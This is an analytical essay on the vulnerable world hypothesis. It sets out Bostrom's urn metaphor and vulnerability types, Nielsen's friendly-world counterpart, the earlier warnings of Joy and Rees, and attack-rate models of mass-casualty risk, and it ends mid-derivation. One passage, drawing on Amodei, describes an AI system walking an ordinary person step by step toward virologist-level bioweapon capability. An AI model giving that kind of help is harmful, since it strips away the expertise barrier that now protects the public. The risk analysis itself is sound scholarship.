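# Whether governance must assume that some technologies make catastrophe cheap to cause

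## Two opposed assumptions about future technology

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that continued research will eventually produce a technology that devastates the civilization that discovers it, unless that civilization first becomes far better at policing its members and making its states cooperate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and standard definition in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Global Policy, 2019). In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen named a rough opposite, the friendly world hypothesis, which is the idea that such a discovery is extremely unlikely.

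The disagreement matters for government because the two views lead to different policies. A state that expects discoveries to be safe can fund research freely and deal with harms as they appear, while one that expects somebody to find a cheap method of mass killing may have to act before the method exists and before anyone knows what it will be.

### Easy nukes and the urn of inventions

Bostrom introduces his hypothesis with a thought experiment based on real events. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard, who went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult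 and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but his colleagues won't stop publishing unless he tells them why, and that would reveal it. In Bostrom's scenario, he still reaches President Roosevelt with Einstein's help, as he did in real life, and the government then bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. Universities close their physics departments. Some of the students and lecturers who have lost their field guess the reason, and a few of them tell their friends to impress them. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently anyway.

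The government could try to restrict the ingredients instead. It cannot eliminate metal, but it might seize batteries and ban glassmaking, though old glass would remain for a long time. In his optimistic version, Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who simply want to see what happens to destroy many cities, and the remaining authorities to resort to paid informers, raids on private homes and summary execution for anyone who keeps the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. Knowledge of how to build the weapons survives the collapse, so the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

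In the real world, the first bomb took an enormous state project. Nine states now have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. A calculation by Nielsen makes this look less inevitable. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost something like $50,000, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The obstacle was the fissile material, not the cost of energy. Nobody chose to put that obstacle there, and Bostrom comments that we were lucky.

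Bostrom generalizes the point by comparing invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet. Bostrom counts the European inventions behind transoceanic conquest as something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although those peoples did not invent the ships. He worries that, while people can forgo an invention, they can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

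Bostrom himself points out a flaw in the image. If the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise, no one can tell dangerous research from protective research, so there is no sense in trying to slow down the first and speed up the second. He therefore suggests imagining balls with different textures, which give some clue to their colour, and elastic bands that tie some of them together, so that one discovery pulls others out after it. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors all grabbing at once. How much warning researchers get of a dangerous discovery is a question about science that the metaphor can't settle.

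### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

The last phrase is Bostrom's term for the way the world works now. It has three features:

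- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough, or step in fast enough, to make a forbidden act virtually impossible, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it.
- Limited global governance. There is no dependable way of solving problems that need the cooperation of all states, especially when vital security interests are involved.
- Diverse motives. People and governments want many different things. A large number act from ordinary self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

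Bostrom calls the world "semi-anarchic" despite its police forces because even well-run states fail to stop every murder, though nearly everyone wants them to. Societies can tolerate that failure rate because one murderer kills few people, but they could not if each murderer were able to destroy a city.

"Devastation" is also defined by a threshold. It means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is roughly 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. The threshold is therefore very high by historical standards, but well below extinction.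 Bostrom chose this level because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. He thinks that many people who distrust surveillance or world government would accept a good deal of either to avoid something like a nuclear holocaust.

The definition is loose in two other ways, both of which make the hypothesis easier to satisfy. It sets no date, so "at some point" could mean next year or five centuries from now. Bostrom also counts scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organizing people as "technology", along with machines.

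### Four types of vulnerability

A technology could devastate civilization in more than one way, and Bostrom sorts the possibilities into four types.

| Type | Bostrom's illustration | How devastation comes about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few ill-disposed people make devastation extremely likely |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it |
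| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people use a technology that carries a hidden risk, and an accident follows |

Only Type-1 concerns cheap misuse by individuals or small groups. The others need no fanatics at all.

"Safe first strike" is Bostrom's variation on the Cold War. Both superpowers eventually had weapons, mainly on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack, so neither could hope to win by shooting first. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track and that one nuclear explosion could wreck other warheads over a much larger radius. Each government would then know that the other could strike first and come through relatively unharmed, which would give it a reason not to wait. The danger comes from the incentives facing normal leaders,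 and building the weapons may still take the resources of a superpower.

In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so the world faces a rise of 15 or 20 degrees instead of the roughly three in actual forecasts. No single driver or factory owner does much damage. In the Type-0 strangelet scenario, a physics experiment creates hypothetical particles of "strange matter" that set off a process converting the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists have analysed this possibility and put the chance at practically nil. Bostrom replies that the analysis could contain a mistake, as the calculations for the Castle Bravo bomb test did in 1954. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

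The types overlap in places. Bostrom remarks in a note that Type-0 could count as the limiting case of Type-1, in which no malicious people are needed. And if a government tests a risky device because it fears a rival will test it first, any resulting catastrophe is partly an accident and partly the result of an incentive.

A single black ball of any type is enough to make the vulnerable world hypothesis true, so it could be true even if no easy means of mass destruction is ever discovered. Nuclear brinkmanship and the slow progress on carbon emissions are evidence about Type-2 dangers, but they don't directly support the claim that loners will one day be able to kill millions. The two dangers also need different remedies, since total surveillance of its citizens would not make a country safer from a rival's first strike, and a treaty between governments does not by itself stop a lone poisoner.

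### The friendly world hypothesis

Nielsen is interested in something close to Type-1. He uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for methods that are simple, easy to carry out and nearly impossible to govern, and that could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage to it. At first he thought that whether such recipes exist depends only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. He came to think that accidents of history also matter, so the same recipe could be ruinous in one world and harmless in another. For example, whether a given virus starts a pandemic depends a great deal on which antibodies people's immune systems can already make.

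He contrasts this with the friendly world hypothesis, which holds that humanity is "extremely unlikely" to attain capabilities that make it "near-inevitable that civilization will be extinguished", even if the semi-anarchic condition persists.

Under the friendly world hypothesis, the black ball is extremely unlikely. This is a stronger claim than the negation of Bostrom's. Nielsen considered using the negation, so that exactly one of the two hypotheses would have to be true, but he decided that this mattered little and preferred a position that somebody might actually hold. To deny Bostrom's claim, a person only has to think that the black ball will not come. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of it could therefore deny the claim and still hardly be at ease about the future.

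The two statements also differ over what counts as disaster. Bostrom writes of devastation, for which the death of 15 per cent of humanity is enough, while Nielsen writes of civilization being extinguished. If a technology were certain to kill a fifth of the world's people and then do no further harm, Bostrom's hypothesis would be true, and Nielsen's, as he worded it, could also be true. A technology that gave civilization an even chance of surviving would make disaster neither "extremely likely" nor "near-inevitable". It would not confirm Bostrom's hypothesis or refute Nielsen's, but governments would still have good reason to take it seriously.

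Nielsen calls his version a very rough converse and says he is unsure of the best wording. He regards the two hypotheses as the ends of a continuum, and most of the positions worth arguing about lie along it. Two people who both say they believe in a vulnerable world may still differ on how likely a dangerous capability is to arrive, how likely it is to lead to disaster once it has, and how large a disaster they have in mind.

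He nevertheless thinks the question is a crux, one that many other disagreements depend on. He writes that for most of his life he took a friendly world for granted. On that view, science is good on balance, and society should pursue it aggressively and restrict only the obviously harmful applications. Governments ban leaded petrol and asbestos, for example, but not the basic chemistry that made both possible. If recipes for ruin exist, that policy is inadequate, because the basic research it leaves unrestricted may uncover them. Nielsen says he now doubts whether open and aggressive research should go on forever, but doesn't know what should replace it. He also complains that many enthusiasts for technology treat the friendly world as obvious and never argue for it. This complaint seems fair, though an assumption that few people have defended may still be correct.

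### Earlier versions: Joy and Rees

The worry that destruction could become easy to cause is older than both names. Bill Joy set it out in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in Wired magazine when he was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies he expected to dominate the twenty-first: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large-scale programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would put accidents and abuses within the reach of individuals and small groups, who would need "knowledge alone" rather than large facilities or rare materials. He called this prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

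Joy thought two features made the danger worse. Engineered organisms and tiny machines might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, so governments could not confine them to secret laboratories as they had confined bomb design. He concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", meaning giving up some dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

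His essay relies on extrapolation, and some of it has aged badly. He thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, would quite likely come within twenty years, but in 2020 no such machine was close to being built. This counts against his timetable and his confidence about nanotechnology. It is weaker evidence about genetic engineering, where he feared a deliberately made plague.

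The cosmologist Martin Rees (2003) made a similar case in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article announcing his book *Our Final Century*. He wrote that ordinary citizens might conceivably gain destructive power once held only by the few people who ran the nuclear superpowers. If millions of people could each use such power independently, one irrational act or even one mistake could kill everyone. In a review also titled *Our Final Century*, Campbell (2003) reported that Rees put the odds of our civilization surviving the century at no better than fifty-fifty. According to The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, he had also bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020, and hoped to lose.

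Rees suspected that the extreme case might be too unstable ever to come about, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Joy's article does not raise this doubt. Long before one person could destroy the world, Rees reasoned, millions of people would be able to cause something on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks. Fear of repeated attacks that no one could prevent might then wear society down until it went into decline, even if nobody ever held a doomsday weapon.

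Joy named his technologies, and both men at some point attached dates to their fears. Bostrom gives no dates and does not tie his hypothesis to any particular invention, which makes it more general and much harder to refute. A missed deadline counts against Joy's argument but not against a claim about every technology that anyone might invent. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, but he thinks people can still judge how plausible it is from what they know about fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics, all of which were probably hard to foresee before people encountered them.

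### Believing the hypothesis and planning for it

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says that proving it is not a main purpose of his paper. His firmest claim is that, given the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that a black ball leads to devastation only if the semi-anarchic condition persists. People could change that condition, so he doesn't conclude that civilization is doomed. A vulnerability can also close again, for instance if somebody develops an affordable defence. Bostrom finds limited promise in restricting technology or changing human motives, and concludes that a general ability to cope with black balls would take extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In the "High-tech Panopticon", his example of such policing, everyone wears cameras and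 microphones. He doesn't recommend building it, but he offers a pro tanto reason for moving in that direction, meaning a reason that has some weight but that other considerations may outweigh. He declines to say whether they do.

Whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true is a separate question from whether governments should plan as though it might be, though the two are often confused. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is probably false can still want some protection in case it is true. Thinking it probably true doesn't commit anyone to a particular protection either, since that protection could be worse than the danger. Bostrom treats the strength of the reason for more surveillance and global governance as "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. On that view, a government needs some idea of the probability, but it can start planning before it knows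 whether the hypothesis is true.

For preventive policing, the probability of a Type-1 vulnerability matters most, and this is narrower than the probability Bostrom's sentence suggests. Close monitoring of individuals is mainly a response to Type-1, and Bostrom himself says it is less central to the other types. Someone who gives the vulnerable world hypothesis a 50 per cent probability, almost entirely because of rivalry between states, has a strong reason to want better international institutions but only a weak reason to want everyone to wear a camera around their neck.

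Bostrom doubts that it would work to wait until a specific danger appears before acting. A monitoring system of the kind he describes would take many years to build, and agreements between states can take decades, but there might be only days or hours to respond. He imagines, for example, that a leading laboratory published a paper last week and that a blogger is now posting an explanation of how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction.

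Nielsen sets a different threshold for the same proposal. He thinks universal surveillance is best considered only if the hypothesis is highly likely to be true and some catastrophic technology is imminent, and he suspects there are other solutions. If Bostrom is right about the timing, though, a government that waits until the danger is imminent has probably waited too long. If it does not wait, it takes a risk that Bostrom also acknowledges, because any despot who gets hold of a standby surveillance system could use it, whether or not a black ball ever appears. More limited steps avoid most of this difficulty. Bostrom lists several, such as background checks for people who work in certain laboratories and better tracking of key biological materials and equipment, and a government could justify those at a much lower probability than it would need for the Panopticon. He warns that they would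 cover only some of the scenarios, and perhaps only for a time.

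## How cheap is cheap enough: capability, motive and damage

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a few ill-disposed people make devastation extremely likely. Whether a weapon creates one depends on how easy it is to use and how many people each use kills. In Bostrom's account, the more destructive a single attack is, the less easy it has to be for the world to count as vulnerable.

Bostrom illustrates this with three imaginary technologies. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. He says this would definitely be a vulnerability, although no single attacker would be likely to devastate civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and smuggling them into hundreds of cities would still be very hard. The danger is that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city.

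In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. A well-resourced terrorist organization would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom thinks this might not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that can kill billions if released at a single point. He expects this would destroy civilization within a few years.

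The second and third technologies are equally hard to use, so the difference between a serious terrorist problem and the end of civilization comes entirely from the damage per attack. No single level of difficulty therefore separates tolerable technologies from intolerable ones. Whether a technology is tolerable depends on how many people could carry out an attack, how many of them would, and how much harm each attack does.

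### The expected number of attacks

The first two of these, together with the chance that an attempt works, give a simple model:

expected attacks per year = people able to attack × share of them who try in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds

"Able" has to mean able to do the whole job, including getting the materials and delivering the weapon. Suppose a million people are able, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year, and every attempt succeeds. There would then be one attack per year on average, with two or three in some years and none in others. If the people act independently, the chance of a year with no attack is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37 per cent. The chance of five such years in a row is less than 1 per cent.

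If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the expected number falls to 0.1 per year and the chance of a quiet year rises to about 90 per cent, but the chance of a quiet decade is again 37 per cent. Making an attack ten times harder to complete makes the danger build up ten times more slowly. Cutting the number of able people or the share who try by a factor of ten would have the same effect.

The rate of attacks a society could survive depends on how much damage each attack does. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. The table shows how many attacks it would take to reach that threshold. It also shows, assuming a million people are able to attack, the yearly probability of a successful attack per person at which that many attacks would be expected within a decade.

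| Deaths per attack | Attacks that would kill 1.2 billion people | Yearly chance per able person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 10 million | 120 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 100 million | 12 | 1 in 830,000 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | 1 in 10 million |

A government would want to stay far below these rates. If one attack can kill over a billion people and the government wants at most a 1 per cent chance of such an attack per century, each of the million people able to carry one out can have at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of succeeding in a given year. No background check could show that a person's chance is that low.

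The weakest part of the model is its assumption that people act independently. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind, the idea of another would be prominent everywhere, so attacks might come in clusters. Governments would also react to the first attack, perhaps drastically, which might reduce the rate of attacks. Both effects matter if devastation takes hundreds of attacks, but they make little difference if the first attack is enough.

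Technologies that need a team don't fit the model well either. If one person in a million would join a plot to kill millions, five people chosen at random would almost never all be willing. Real groups form because a leader recruits and persuades people, and each recruit is another person who might talk to the police. The model would then need to count the groups that could hold together for a year, which is hard to estimate from the number of trained individuals.

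For the easiest technologies, nearly everyone is able to cause harm and almost every attempt succeeds, so the outcome depends on how many people are willing to try. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat of punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. If 8,000 people each killed 150,000, the total would reach 1.2 billion. Bostrom bases his one-in-a-million estimate on a judgement about the diversity of human character, not on a survey or a count of attackers.

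### Sotos's model of biotechnology

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) worked out how long civilizations would last, on Earth or elsewhere, if a single attack were always enough to end one. Astronomers need that number to estimate how many civilizations there are in the galaxy to talk to.

His model has two parameters. E is the number of "entities", which may be individuals, groups or states, that control some means of ending civilization. P is the chance that any one of them will use it in a given year. Sotos assumes that E and P stay constant, that the entities act independently, that the weapon never fails, and that civilization ends the first time anybody uses it. The chance that civilization is still there after y years is then:

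(1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this equal to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. The formula has no separate term for the chance of success because Sotos counts in E only those who could make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it on the necessary scale. He puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. With E at 2, a median survival of at least 1,000 years requires P, the yearly chance for each, to be no more than 0.00035.

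Sotos worries that biotechnology could raise E enormously. People will keep developing it because they want cures, and organisms that reproduce and spread by themselves make delivery much easier. To estimate how many people might be able to exploit a future genetic technique, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more articles.

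Sotos calculates that if E were 10,000 and P were one in ten million, there would be a 1 per cent chance of civilization ending within about ten years, and its median survival time would be about 700 years. He also imagines hospitals around the world employing a million people who routinely write genetic programs for individual patients and package them in viruses, for instance to treat cancer. If each of these people could end civilization, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk down to 1 per cent per decade. Sotos thinks that may be impossible, given human nature. If the number of entities grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

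The formula is correct, but its results depend on its inputs. Writing five papers that involve genetic techniques doesn't make someone able to build a pandemic virus, much less one that would end civilization. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people were engineering organisms, and that the technique he has in mind does not yet exist. He counts authors to estimate how many people might be able to exploit the technique if it were discovered, so his results are conditional on that discovery.

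P is harder to pin down than E. With 180,000 capable people, a P of one in ten million gives a median survival of about 39 years, and a P of one in a billion gives about 3,900. Nobody has the data to distinguish between these two values. To be 95 per cent confident that P is below one in a billion, an observer would have to watch a million capable people for 3,000 years without seeing a single attack. In a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a stated chance of 0.001 or 0.00001 is essentially "a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". This is a good reason to distrust Sotos's figures in decades and centuries, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that P is negligible.

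Sotos claims that his estimates are, if anything, too optimistic, because letting P vary around an average would make survival less likely. That is true if P varies because some individuals are more dangerous than others, though the effect is slight as long as everyone's chance of attacking is small. If P varies because we don't know its true value, survival becomes more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that no capable person would ever attack and an even chance that attacks would come at a rate of 0.2 per year. Putting the average rate of 0.1 into the formula gives civilization about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a century. But there is an even chance that no attack ever comes, so the correct figure is about one in two. The formula therefore exaggerates the long-run danger when the rate is uncertain, although the uncertainty makes hardly any difference over a year or two.

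Sotos argues that the danger could last for centuries even if somebody found a remedy for each vulnerability within a year or so. New vulnerabilities could keep appearing, much as hackers keep finding new flaws in software after companies have repaired the old ones. Nobody knows whether biology allows so many different attacks, and Sotos calls his examples speculative.

The choice of endpoint matters too. Sotos describes an earlier model that Cooper published in 2013, in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills about half of humanity. Cooper found an average of 8,000 years before extinction. On those figures, however, releases would start at roughly three per day, and the first would probably take the world far past Bostrom's threshold. The population could last for thousands of years after that only because so few people would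 be left to launch attacks.

### What halving the number of attackers would achieve

In Sotos's formula, halving P doubles the median survival time, so trying to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction seems well worthwhile. Bostrom is much less hopeful, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

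His reason is that nobody knows in advance how destructive a black ball would be. If a technology makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could actually kill may be roughly equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization would then be as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution.

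Suppose the number of people required could be anything from 1 to 1,000, and the residual contains 1,000 people. Devastation then follows whatever the number is. Removing 500 of these people saves civilization only if the number is between 500 and 1,000. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is 0.30 ÷ 3, or 10 per cent, because a doubling covers 0.30 of a power of ten and the whole range covers three. If the range instead runs from 1 to a million and the residual contains a million people, the chance that halving the residual saves civilization is 0.30 ÷ 6, or 5 per cent. Both figures are Bostrom's. With a residual of 8,000, or one person in a million, and a range that reaches at least that far, halving the residual reduces the risk of devastation by about 8 per cent.

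How much halving the residual helps depends on how it compares with the number of people required. If 32 people are willing and the number required is between 1 and 1,000, the chance of devastation is about 50 per cent, and halving the residual lowers it to 40 per cent, which removes a fifth of the risk. If 8,000 people are willing and no possible technology requires more than 1,200 of them, halving the residual does not reduce the risk.

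Bostrom and Sotos reach different conclusions because Bostrom treats the residual as a fixed group of people who will all act once they can, and asks whether there are enough of them, while Sotos asks how long it will be before the first one acts. If one fatal attack is expected every year, halving the rate lowers the chance of at least one attack over a decade only from almost 100 per cent to 99.3 per cent. If one is expected every thousand years, halving the rate lowers that chance from 1 per cent to half a per cent. Reducing the number of willing people is therefore valuable only when attacks would otherwise be rare.

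Even then, the extra time might be useful. Bostrom makes an exception for a technology that only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use at first. Screening those specialists more closely could noticeably reduce the risk for the first few years, while others prepare for the time when an average person can use it too.

### Who would want to do it

This arithmetic is of little use without some idea of how many people would try. Émile Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that researchers who study threats to human survival had hardly discussed the question. Torres calls the danger "agential risk" and includes people who might cause a catastrophe by mistake or on purpose. Sotos's P is similarly broad. It covers greed, mental illness and ineptitude as well as hatred, so it is larger than the share of people who want civilization to end.

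The direct evidence is mostly individual cases. Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and, in his view, would probably have used them. These cases show that some groups are willing, but two examples aren't enough to estimate a yearly rate. Counting the groups that have sought such weapons would probably miss many people who would use a weapon that was easy to obtain but would never pursue a difficult one. It would also include some who wanted the weapon mainly as a threat.

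The chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims among people who want to kill on a large scale: killing a large part of the human population, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these aims. Someone who hopes that a purified remnant will inherit the Earth, for example, would not want a weapon that kills everyone.

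This affects the model because the share of people who would attack depends on how much damage the attack would do. "Very easy nukes" would appeal to anyone who hates a particular city, and to extortionists who don't especially want to kill anybody. A germ that kills billions would probably kill the attacker's own family and allies, so fewer people are likely to want to release it. That makes the last row of the table somewhat less alarming than it looks. This deterrent fails, though, if people misjudge what they have, since someone who means to infect only one city may start a pandemic.

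In *Enlightenment now*, Pinker (2018) thinks the numbers are small enough to be reassuring. He argues that only a "genocidal sliver" of people want to commit mass murder, only some of those could devise an effective cyber or biological weapon, and only some of their schemes would work. Of those that did, only a few would end civilization rather than cause a disaster "after which life goes on".

This is the attack-rate model with an added term for damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, wants to commit mass murder. If one in a hundred of them is competent, one in a hundred of the competent ones succeeds, and one in a hundred successes ends civilization, the expected number of people who end civilization is 0.008. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's figure of one in a million and still think the present danger is small.

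But a Type-1 technology would change the fractions that keep Pinker's total low. If even incompetent people can make the weapon, incompetence no longer protects anyone, and if one release kills billions, most successes are catastrophic. The only remaining limit is the fraction of people who are willing, and 8,000 willing people are far too many. Pinker's argument explains well why mass murderers have not done more harm so far, but it holds for the future only if destructive technologies stay difficult to use or limited in their effects, which is the point in dispute.

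### Whether totalitarianism creates attackers

The size of the apocalyptic residual may also depend on politics. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed group of people. He proposes that totalitarianism, meaning both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them, radicalizes a significant fraction of the people in it.

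He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. As an astrophysics student during China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and the military later recruits her to work at a secret radio base. When a message from an alien civilization warns humanity not to reply, she replies and invites the aliens to invade, because she has come to despise the human race.

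Ćirković worries about a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to guard against the residual, the surveillance gradually leads to totalitarianism, and totalitarianism radicalizes more people. He recommends opposing totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalize people they have damaged.

The mechanism is plausible, but Ćirković supports it with a novel and the work of political theorists such as Hannah Arendt. He doesn't count how many would-be mass killers have come from totalitarian societies. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. The cult's beliefs might qualify as totalitarian under Ćirković's broad definition, but a definition that broad makes the claim less useful for deciding which governments or policies to avoid.

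Bostrom's logarithmic argument also limits how much the effect could raise or lower the risk. On his assumptions, if totalitarianism accounted for half of the residual, eliminating totalitarianism would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. A surveillance state that doubled the number of people who want to destroy the world would likewise raise the risk only modestly. The effect would matter much more if attacks were rare and the first one fatal, because the expected number of attacks would then rise or fall in proportion to the residual. Ćirković claims only that a smaller residual would help to gain time.

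### Ability and motive

In the model so far, ability and motive are unrelated, so people who could make a weapon are as likely as anyone else to want to kill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to kill strangers at great risk to themselves.

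Amodei acknowledges exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Aum Shinrikyo had enough skill to release nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Amodei thinks such cases become famous because they are so unusual, and he notes that none of the attackers used a contagious agent.

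If Amodei is right about the correlation, AI could remove a protection that few people notice. He fears that a sufficiently capable AI system could guide an ordinary person through a long, complicated process, as technical support does with a computer problem, until a disturbed loner has the capability of a trained virologist. People who gained the ability this way would have skipped the years of training that now tend to exclude the unstable and the aimless.

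An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100,000 experts are able to carry out an attack, and each has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of doing so in a given year. That gives one expected attack every thousand years. Now suppose a new tool makes ten million people able to attack, each with the one-in-a-million chance from the earlier example. The expected number is now ten attacks per year. This is a ten-thousandfold increase, because there are a hundred times as many able people and each is a hundred times more likely to attack.

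The correlation may be weaker than this. Amodei concedes, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that "many terrorists are at least relatively well-educated". This doesn't refute him, because a degree doesn't give someone the ability to make a pathogen, but it does weaken the idea that education and a career keep people from mass violence. Sotos raises the possibility that someone might acquire the skills specifically to end civilization. Training would not screen out such a person, and in his model one of them, once qualified, is enough to reduce survival time to zero.

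Even if capability and motive are uncorrelated, a tool that makes a hundred times as many people capable of an attack would produce a hundred times as many attacks. If the people who are now capable are less likely than others to want to attack, AI would break that correlation and the increase would be even greater. The case for concern about AI therefore rests mainly on how many people it would make capable, which is a question about measured performance rather than psychology.

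Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that disturbed people might not use a biological weapon even if they could. Biological attacks may well infect the attacker, don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and are hard to aim at anyone in particular. The work could also take months, even with an AI system explaining every step, and most disturbed loners may not have the patience.

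Instructions alone would probably not break the correlation entirely. They replace knowledge, but an attacker still needs the patience and discipline to follow them, and Amodei thinks discipline is one of the things that separate the virologist from the loner. A system that did more of the work itself would require less discipline from the attacker.

Amodei calls all this "very flimsy protection". He argues that people's motives can change for any reason or none, and that ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have been willing to spend a great deal of time and effort. Advances in biology might also make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a motive they now lack. These replies show that the share of people who would try is unlikely to be zero, but not how large it is. Amodei says he would bet against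 an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he expects the danger to add up over millions of people and a few years.

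## Whether such technologies exist and would be discovered

Models of attack rates, such as Sotos's, assume that somebody has already discovered a dangerous technique, so they can't be used to determine whether one exists. The historical evidence is encouraging. Bostrom himself thinks invention has had an overwhelmingly positive effect overall. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries, and no invention has destroyed humanity. Bostrom attributes humanity's survival to luck, since he doesn't think technology policy has been especially careful or wise. Another possible explanation is that inventions are not that dangerous.

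### What a safe record is worth

A standard way to estimate a probability from a run of safe outcomes comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Applied to inventions, it assumes that each one has the same chance, p, of being a black ball, regardless of how the others turn out, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before we look at the record.

The chance that n inventions in a row are safe is (1 − p)^n, and the average of this over all values of p is 1 ÷ (n + 1). For n + m inventions the average is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the smaller number by the larger gives the chance that the next m inventions will be safe if the first n were, which is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). Therefore:

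chance of at least one black ball in the next m inventions = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

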